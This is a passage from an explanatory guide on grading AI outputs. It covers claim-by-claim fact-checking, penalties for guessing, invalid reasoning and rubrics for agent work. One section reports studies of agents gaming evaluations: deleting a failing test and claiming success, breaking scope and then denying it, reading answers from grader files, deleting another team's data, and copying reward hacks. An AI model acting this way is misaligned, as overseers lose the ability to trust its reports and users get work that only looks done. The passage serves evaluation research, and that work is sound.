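Each claim then has to make sense by itself. A grader who sees only "won a national prize for it" can't tell who won or what for, so the claim becomes "Ada Lund won a national prize for Tarn Bridge." Claims, like criteria, also have to keep their conditions, because "You get a refund" is false without "if the repair fails".

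The next step is to find evidence. The archive's note is short enough to give the grader in full. If the source is a long document or an encyclopedia, a program first has to retrieve the relevant passages, and a poor search can make a true claim look unsupported.

Finally, the grader labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. For the summary of Tarn Bridge, the result is:

| Claim | Evidence in the note | Label |
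|---|---|---|
| Tarn Bridge opened in 1931 | "opened in 1931" | supported |
| Ada Lund designed Tarn Bridge | "designed by Ada Lund" | supported |
| Ada Lund won a national prize for Tarn Bridge | none | not found |
| Tarn Bridge is 240 metres long | "240 metres long" | supported |
| Tarn Bridge carries two railway tracks | "one railway track" | contradicted |

A claim that can't be found in the source is more likely to be invented if the source is complete. If a shop's policy contains no Section 4.2, the section doesn't exist, but someone may have won a prize that Wikipedia doesn't mention. In Min and colleagues' study, annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's own page did.

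### Why precision alone rewards saying little

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. The source supports three of the summary's five claims, so its precision is 60%. Factual recall is the share of needed facts that the answer contains. Suppose the reader needs six facts from the note: the opening year, the designer, the length, the number of tracks, the ban on heavy trains, and the cracks. The summary gives three of them correctly, so its recall is 50%.

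A model could get perfect precision by writing only "Tarn Bridge opened in 1931." Its one claim is supported, but its recall is one in six, or about 17%, and a railway engineer who relied on it would not learn about the cracks.

Padding an answer also raises its precision. If the model added five safe restatements, such as "The bridge opened in the twentieth century" and "The bridge is more than 200 metres long", eight of its ten claims would be supported. Precision would rise from 60% to 80%, although the reader would learn nothing new and both errors would remain.

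The F1 score combines the two measures in a way that punishes a low value on either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It gives the original summary 55% and the one-sentence answer 29%. But to measure recall, someone has to write a list of required facts. A rubric's completeness criteria are such a list.

### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore (2023) made claim-by-claim checking a standard method. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and a second group checked each claim against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the biographies, two people checked the same claims, and the last column shows how often they agreed.

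| System | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Claims supported | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 90% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 88% |

All three systems are obsolete, but some of the patterns are still useful. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and later claims in a biography were less reliable than earlier ones. Checking only the opening sentences would therefore have overstated the biographies' accuracy.

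The formula counts only the biographies that a system agreed to write. ChatGPT declined about one request in seven, and Min and colleagues think this improved its precision. They acknowledge that their score doesn't measure recall.

The score also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They are reasonable for a biography checked against Wikipedia, but much less so for medical advice, where a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date.

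To avoid the cost of human checking, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each claim. Its estimates of a system's overall score differed from the human figure by less than 2%. It could still misjudge more than 2% of individual claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced the fixed source with Google Search, so it can check claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers badly and against more recent information. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader and F1@K as the score. The recall part of F1@K is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is the number of facts that people would want in an answer of that kind.

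In HalluLens, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but its F1@64, which also takes recall into account, was only 73.5%. If those averages came from a single answer, its recall would be about 61%, or 39 supported facts out of 64. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% with K set at 64 and 66.4% with K set at 178, so the score depends heavily on how much detail the evaluator thinks people want. This kind of recall also counts any supported fact, so an answer with 64 minor facts could get full marks for recall while leaving out the one the user needed.

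### Legal answers and planted errors

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) adapts the method to questions about legal documents. It splits an answer into self-contained units of information, called "Legal Data Points", and checks each against the document for correctness and relevance, without needing a reference answer. It then checks separately for critical omissions. Zhang's experiment with incomplete answers showed that checking only the claims an answer makes would miss these.

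Its agreement with legal experts varies widely between datasets. Nagl reports that its correctness scores correlated with the experts' at .70 on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, but at only .26 on the developers' own data. A grader that scored the same answers on general correctness reached only .02 to .08. The experts agreed with each other on correctness at .77, and at .88 when they worked with the data points. The two kinds of figure may not be strictly comparable, but splitting the answer into data points evidently helped people as well as the model.

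Nagl also points out that splitting organises the checking but doesn't supply weights or a grade. Someone still has to decide whether an invented court case is worse than a wrong date, for example by setting a penalty for the invented case.

Researchers can also test a checker by planting errors in known places. For one part of *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the mistakes that five models made on 200 long financial texts. They then inserted one to three similar mistakes, including misused terms, wrong facts and breaks in the reasoning, into each of 1,800 texts. Each model tested had to find the faulty sentences, explain what was wrong and correct them.

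Precision and recall also apply to the sentences that the model flags. A model that flagged every sentence would find all the errors but would be useless as a proofreader. Separate scores for finding, explaining and correcting errors also show where a model fails. Models trained for finance wrote moderately good analyses but lacked the basic skill of auditing a text, so expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that a model will notice false statements about it.

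Another part of the test concerns numbers from a database of Chinese share prices and company figures. Zhu and colleagues give one score for the answer and another for the rows and fields the model used to reach it. A model may report the correct profit figure after reading the wrong year's row, if profit was the same in both years. Only the second score would show that the answer wasn't based on the right data.

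### Citations in long research reports

A citation makes a claim easier to check, but a model can also invent one. Zhu and colleagues mention that two reports the consulting firm Deloitte prepared for authorities in Australia and Canada contained made-up references and incorrect citations linked to AI.

To check a citation fully, the grader opens the link to see whether the cited document exists, finds the passage the claim relies on, and decides whether it supports the claim as worded. Code can do some of this, such as testing whether a quotation appears in the document. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim needs judgement because a passage can exist without proving the point, as Nagl notes about graders' own evidence.

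Precision and recall can also be used to score a report's citations. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims and cites a source for 30 of them, and 24 of those citations support their claims. Its precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is 80%, but its recall, the share of all claims with a supporting citation, is only 60%. A report could raise its precision by citing only its safest claims.

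An answer can cite sources and still be wrong. Min and colleagues found little correlation between PerplexityAI's citations and the accuracy of its claims. They examined 30 of its unsupported claims, and in 13 cases a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. One biography called a baseball player "Pitcher of the Year" when he had been Pitcher of the Week.

Following every link in a long report is slow, so some tests check a report against facts that experts have collected in advance. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, such as comparing companies or looking up government policies. Experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, about 20 per task, and confirmed the facts in authoritative sources. Roughly 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document. The grader needs only the report and the criteria,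 not a web search.

To choose a grader, the researchers had two or three experts mark 20 reports on 402 criteria. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.715, and they settled their 65 disagreements by discussion. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the agreed verdicts 84.25% of the time, the best result of the 11 set-ups tested. GPT-5.5 reached 79.35% with high reasoning effort and 75.95% with reasoning off. The overall ranking of research agents had a correlation of 0.89 with a human ranking.

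The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%. The score is a form of factual recall because it measures how many of the expected facts and requirements a report covers. It is a poor measure of precision because no criterion deducts points for invented claims. Some criteria require a particular source, but a grader that doesn't open links can't check whether the source supports the report's claims.

A thorough evaluation would use expert criteria and also check the report's claims. Wang and colleagues mention one test, DeepResearchEval, that pairs quality scores with fact-checking by web search.

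### Detecting guesses without a source

If no source is at hand, a program can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that has learned a fact should keep giving it, while one that is guessing will often give different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

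Comparing the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they are spread. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times what year Tarn Bridge opened. If all ten answers mean 1931, the entropy is 0. If five mean 1931, three mean 1934 and two mean 1928, it is about 1.5 bits. Ten different years would give the maximum of 3.3 bits. The evaluator sets a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. For a long answer, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each important claim.

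The method detects uncertainty rather than error. A model that learned a common misconception in training will repeat it every time, so its entropy is zero. A question with several good answers, such as a request for a restaurant recommendation, can produce high entropy without any mistake.

Wrong answers can also cluster. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. The disagreement between 2 and 3 might have raised suspicion, but voting among the ten answers could not have produced the correct one.

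Graders can also be consistent without being accurate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was among the most consistent graders and also the least accurate. It gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0% of the criteria but was right only 75.62% of the time.

Another option is to ask a second model whether the answer is true, without giving it any evidence. This works mainly on questions that are easy for the second model. According to Nagl, *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues, found that graders without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the graders can answer themselves. He also cites a study in which accuracy at judging rose and fell with accuracy at solving. But a model can still misjudge an answer to a question it can solve, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4.

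Kalai and colleagues help explain the connection by showing how to turn any language model into a true-or-false classifier, which accepts statements to which the model assigns a high enough probability. For a model that has only been pretrained on text, the rate of errors in what it writes is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Errors are hard to avoid for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

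A model is most likely to invent an answer when the fact is rare, and another model trained on similar text is unlikely to know that fact either. A grader therefore most needs a document, a search engine or a reference answer when it checks rare facts. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may occasionally accept a confident bluff as correct.

### Scoring "I don't know"

A model can answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

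Kalai and colleagues argue that a major reason hallucinations persist is that developers improve their models on exam-style tests, where a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1-to-10 rubric, but its wording suggests that an admission of ignorance could score below a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations. A rubric can therefore also encourage bluffing unless its author specifies how to score an honest "I don't know".

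The obvious remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t = p(1 + t) − t

This is above zero only when

p > t / (1 + t)

The break-even confidence for a penalty of t is therefore t/(1 + t). With no penalty it is 0, so the model should always guess. The model should answer if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1, more than 75% sure when the penalty is 3, and more than 90% sure when the penalty is 9.

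The same reasoning applies to other point values. In the shop's rubric, telling the customer that no refund is due yet earns 3 points, and stating a right that the policy doesn't contain loses 5. A chatbot that could either make a definite statement about refunds or refer the customer to a colleague would gain by making the statement only if it were more than 62.5% sure, which is 5/(3 + 5). If the manager wants the chatbot to be more careful, she needs a larger penalty.

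Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Earlier versions of the American SAT used them, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. They want tests to state the required confidence in the instructions, and they want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. To require a confidence of c, the penalty has to be c/(1 − c). (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

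If the instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a test partly measures whether a model happens to be as cautious as the test's author wanted. Stating the penalty also lets evaluators check whether the model becomes more cautious as the required confidence rises. A model can adjust its caution correctly only if it has a realistic sense of how often it is right, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models do.

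The simplest way to express uncertainty is to say "I don't know", but a good answer may also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. "Sometime in the 1930s" is more useful than a refusal and safer than a made-up date, but a three-way score has no obvious category for it.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. A model grader compared each reply with a reference answer and marked it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

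The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including partially correct answers and abstentions:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 4 partially right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 16, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get fully right. But only 20% of all its responses are wrong. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, not how often a user will see a false statement.

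The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The table's rates for Gemini, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The GPT-6.2 rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
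| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

These differences don't match differences in general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the firm's overall index in November and second for the share of these questions it answered correctly, but it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer.

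Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that most models in 2025 gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. By October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on the revised test, though its questions differ from those in the original.

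The choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a combined score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong if the 2025 formula still applies. That formula reproduces the published scores of both Gemini models to within a point. The next table shows how the three models would rank under different penalties.

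| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 (published score) | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Opus scores highest if errors carry no penalty, Carbon if an error cancels out one right answer, and Argon if an error cancels out nine. Someone brainstorming quiz questions and someone checking drug doses could reasonably choose different models based on the same results.

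The last row uses the same answers from each model. If the instructions had stated a penalty of 9, a model that can estimate its own accuracy well would have declined many more questions, and Opus might have scored far better than −91.

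## How is work caught that only looks right?

A fact-check would miss an invalid step in a solution that reaches the right number. It would also miss a program that passes its tests only because an agent deleted the test it failed. To catch such work, the grader has to examine the steps that led to the result and what else changed along the way.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a maths problem asks for the smallest value of a + 1/a when a is positive. One solution tries a = 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 2.5 and about 3.33, and concludes that the answer is 2. That is correct, but three trials can't rule out a smaller value somewhere else. A valid solution starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

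(√a − 1/√a)² ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives a − 2 + 1/a ≥ 0, so a + 1/a is always at least 2, and it equals 2 when a = 1.

A grader that compares only final answers gives both solutions full marks. The difference matters as soon as someone reuses the method. Trying 1, 2 and 3 in a + 2/a gives 3, 3 and about 3.67, which suggests a minimum of 3, but the smallest value for positive a is about 2.83.

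Graders can catch what Chen and colleagues call "spurious reasoning" by using a rubric to check whether each step follows from the previous ones and covers every case it is said to cover.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach the right answer to inequality problems through faulty steps. One model grader checked the final answer, and four others looked for particular faults in the steps, such as a general conclusion drawn from a few special values. Fewer than 10% of the solutions by OpenAI's o1 passed every check. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when the steps had to be sound as well as the answer correct.

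Many problems require a proof and have no final number to compare. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts mark language models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and the other models earned less than 5%. When language models graded some of the same work, they gave up to 20 times as many points as the experts did. Current models write far better proofs, so these scores are a poor guide to their ability, but the gap between graders shows that a model can give far too much credit to a confident argument that doesn't hold.

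A grader that relies on a reference proof may also reject a valid but unfamiliar step. Mathematicians can avoid this by having the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### Three judgments that a committee failed

Legal writing has no automatic checker like Lean, and a model can grade it badly even with official criteria and an answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, the candidate reads a case and drafts the judgment.

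The official examining committee marked the three judgments. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, with eight criteria from the committee's documents and a list of 12 points from the correct solution.

| Judgment written by | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of law (of 30), committee | Use of law, GPT-4o | Analysis of facts (of 30), committee | Analysis of facts, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
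| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 |

A judgment passed only if it scored at least 50 points and had no "cardinal errors", which disqualify a candidate whatever the total. All three judgments scored below 50 and contained at least one cardinal error. The committee's and GPT-4o's scores were much closer on language, where GPT-4o gave each judgment 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

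The case concerned a bidder's incomplete document. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask for the missing material before rejecting the bid. Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3), which restricts such additions. The committee found that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue.

GPT-4o's remarks on Bielik's judgment identify this error: they mention Article 107(3) and add that the judgment should have considered Article 107(2). But they describe it as a "minor discrepancy", and GPT-4o deducted only 2 of the 30 points for the use of law. The answer key therefore helped GPT-4o find the mistake, but the criteria did not specify how serious the mistake was.

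The prompt printed in the paper suggests several reasons. It left out the rule on cardinal errors, so the grader wasn't told to treat any mistake as disqualifying. The omission can't be the whole explanation, because the committee's marks were below 50 even without the rule. The criterion for the use of law was also very broad. It covered the choice, interpretation and application of every provision, and didn't describe an answer worth 10 or 20 points.

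The grader also had no copy of the law. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the provisions as "correctly referenced". A program with a list of valid article numbers could have caught the invented ones.

Finally, Karp and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider the 12 points of the answer key but didn't ask it for a verdict on each one. A stricter rubric would turn each point into a separate question, such as "Does the judgment say that the buyer should have asked for the missing document?" The grader would then have to answer no to that question before awarding any points for the law. Karp and colleagues didn't test such a rubric, so it's unknown how much it would have helped.

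The study is also small for such a broad title. It used three judgments and one grader, which newer models have since replaced. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, though its members said the poor quality made this irrelevant. They admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

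### Why a final message or a passed test is weak evidence

Users often read only an agent's final message. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a project's tests. When it couldn't convert one, it deleted that test and then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. It mentioned the deletion in its working notes, but not beside the tick. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

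Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in tests where a model had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models did so at least once, and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report, gives the rates as 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

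A passed test is better evidence than a model's message, but it covers only what the test's author thought to check. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of it ready to add to the projects as it stood. The usual faults were poor code quality, too few new tests, and missing documentation or formatting.

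METR followed this with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports, and a fix counts as successful if it passes automated tests. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected about half of the agents' successful fixes, after adjusting for the fact that maintainers sometimes reject good human work too. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments, so some of the rejected fixes may have needed only small changes.

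Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises with known solutions. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they searched the web for published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files.

### What graders inspect instead

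The most direct check is to inspect the state the agent leaves behind. If an agent says it has cancelled a flight, the grader looks in the booking database. Code can often do this by comparing the database with the expected result.

A state check can still reward an agent for doing nothing. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct result is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks. The rubric should also require the agent to tell the customer that the request isn't allowed. Designers can find this fault by running a do-nothing agent before testing a real one.

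The state also doesn't show how the agent reached it, so the grader needs the full record of the agent's actions. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent succeeds using information it wasn't supposed to have. For example, a coding agent might copy the finished fix from a newer version of the program. Its code could be identical to an honest solution, so only the record would reveal the copying.

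Such records are often too long for people to read in full. UK AISI had a language model flag suspicious actions, adjusted it to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats its published rates as minimums because the model may still miss cases. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed some.

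Cheating rates also depend on which runs are counted. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes and compares this with NIST's figure of 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failed attempts, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

Graders also need to look for side effects, or changes outside the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check on free space would have passed this run. To catch the damage, the grader has to compare the whole store before and after the run and know which files were in use.

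The grader can check the agent's honesty by comparing each claim in its final message with the record of what it did. The message should also disclose what the agent skipped, changed or failed to do, because a message can be true in every statement and still omit that the agent deleted a test.

Agents' logs have so far been fairly reliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every one. The collection covers only known incidents, and an agent that had erased its traces would be less likely to appear in it.

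### OctoBench scores the whole run

In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a rubric to everything a coding agent does during a task. The benchmark measures whether the agent followed its instructions, which is a separate question from whether its code works. The instructions come from several places, including the user's request, the project's rule files and the descriptions of the agent's tools. A check might test whether the agent read a file before editing it, or avoided a command that the project forbids.

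The benchmark has 217 tasks and 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task. The researchers first had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then drafted checks from the task instructions and the records of those attempts, and merged duplicates. People and models reviewed the checks together. In a human audit, more than 95% of the checks were objective and answerable from the evidence. The checks may still miss problems that arise only when an agent takes an approach the GPT-5.1 agent never tried.

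During a test, software logs every exchange between the agent and its model. Three model graders then use the log to judge each check, and the researchers average the graders' scores. The researchers leave out checks that did not apply, such as a rule about deleting files when the agent deleted none.

Ding and colleagues report the average share of checks that an agent passes and the share of runs in which it passes every check. An agent that passes 30 of 32 checks in one run and all 32 in the next scores about 97% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The eight models tested passed 80% to 86% of checks, but they passed every check in only 10% to 28% of their runs.

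Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the runs, because fewer than 1% of runs would have been perfect if its failures had been spread evenly. Most of the other models also followed instructions less well as the exchanges grew longer.

Grading errors affect the stricter measure much more. If a grader wrongly failed 3% of the checks an agent had met, and these errors were independent, about 63% of perfect runs with 33 checks would appear to contain a violation. Peng and colleagues used coding runs from OctoBench tasks, and even the best grader made errors on them. The share of perfect runs may therefore be too low, although graders also overlook real violations.

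The separate checks also help agents repair their work. When the researchers gave agents a list of the checks they had failed and had them try again, ChatGLM-4.6's share of perfect runs rose from 21% to 38%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 38% to 46%.

### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker lists cheating rates for 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

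The table combines rates from the tracker with rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
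| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so the choice of model clearly matters. But an average of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. Someone planning to use the model for one kind of work would need the results for each scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

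Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams of agents with a shared record of submissions. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could copy one another.

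Cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Removing a detected cheat from the shared record is therefore probably better than marking it as failed, which leaves it there for other agents to copy.

### A rubric for a bug fix

Suppose a library's website is meant to charge 20 cents for each day a book is late, but it also charges readers who return a book on the due date. The library asks an agent to fix this. A rubric for the job could have five criteria.

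| Criterion | Evidence | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is gone | Returns before, on and after several due dates, in test cases the agent hasn't seen | Code |
| Other tests still pass | The original tests, run on the changed program in a clean copy | Code |
| The agent didn't alter tests to make them pass | The test files before and after, and the record of commands | Code finds the changes, and a reviewer judges them |
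| The change is maintainable | The changed lines and the code around them | A maintainer, or a model grader whose verdicts match maintainers' on a sample |
| The report is true and mentions anything skipped | The final message, the record and the grader's own test results | A model grader, with a person for doubtful cases |

The grader should use its own copy of the original tests, because the agent could have edited the ones in the project. If the agent can reach live data, the rubric also needs a criterion for side effects, such as "no reader's existing fines have changed".

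Suppose one agent adds a rule that sets the fine to zero on 3 March, the date in the bug report. The reported case now works, but the code fails the new test cases, which use other dates. A maintainer would also reject the rule on sight.

Another agent corrects the due date calculation but breaks the one for public holidays. It deletes the holiday test and reports, "All tests pass," which is true of the remaining tests. Running the original tests reveals the new fault, comparing the files reveals the deletion, and the report fails because it omits both.

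A third agent makes the right correction and finds an old test that passes only if the fine on the due date is 20 cents. It changes the test and explains why in its report. A purely automatic rubric would wrongly fail this agent on two checks, because the original test no longer passes and the test file has changed. The reviewer should accept the change, since the old test required the fault that the library wanted fixed. The rubric's author can prevent the first of these failures by removing the old test from the grader's copy before any agent starts work.

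## How are the dimension scores combined?

Once a grader has judged every criterion, people usually want a single number to compare two chatbots or decide whether to release one. The rule for combining the verdicts can change which answer ranks highest, even when everyone agrees on the verdicts themselves.

### The standard formula

Most rubrics use a weighted sum. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, which is negative for a penalty, and a value vᵢ, which is 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with levels can take values in between, so 1 out of 2 for clarity gives 0.5. The score is

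score = clip(Σ wᵢvᵢ / W⁺)

where W⁺ is the sum of the positive weights alone, and "clip" turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1.

In the shop's rubric, W⁺ is 10, so answers A, B and C, with 10, 0 and 5 points, score 1.0, 0 and 0.5. Without the negative criterion, B, which is mostly made up, would also score 0.5 and tie with C, which is true but incomplete.

A rubric with only penalties has no positive points to divide by. In that case, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch starts at 1 and subtracts the fraction of the total penalty points that the answer triggers. If the penalties total 20 points and an answer triggers one worth 5, it scores 0.75. Nagl advises doing all such calculations in code, because language models make mistakes when adding.

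### Can strength on one dimension make up for failure on another?

The manager could also score each dimension and then combine the three results. Completeness is worth 8 points, so A gets 8/8 = 1, while B and C get 3/8 = 0.375. All three answers get 1 for clarity. For accuracy, an answer gets 0 if it invents anything and 1 otherwise, so A and C get 1 and B gets 0. The table shows the totals under five rules.

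| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points formula | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain mean of the dimensions | 1 | 0.458 | 0.792 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0 | 0.721 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| All must be perfect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B gets almost half marks under the plain mean because its clear writing partly offsets its inventions, an effect called compensation. C also scores much higher than under the points formula, mainly because completeness, which carried 8 of the 10 positive points in that formula, now counts for only a third of the score. Weighting the dimensions equally is therefore also a choice of weights.

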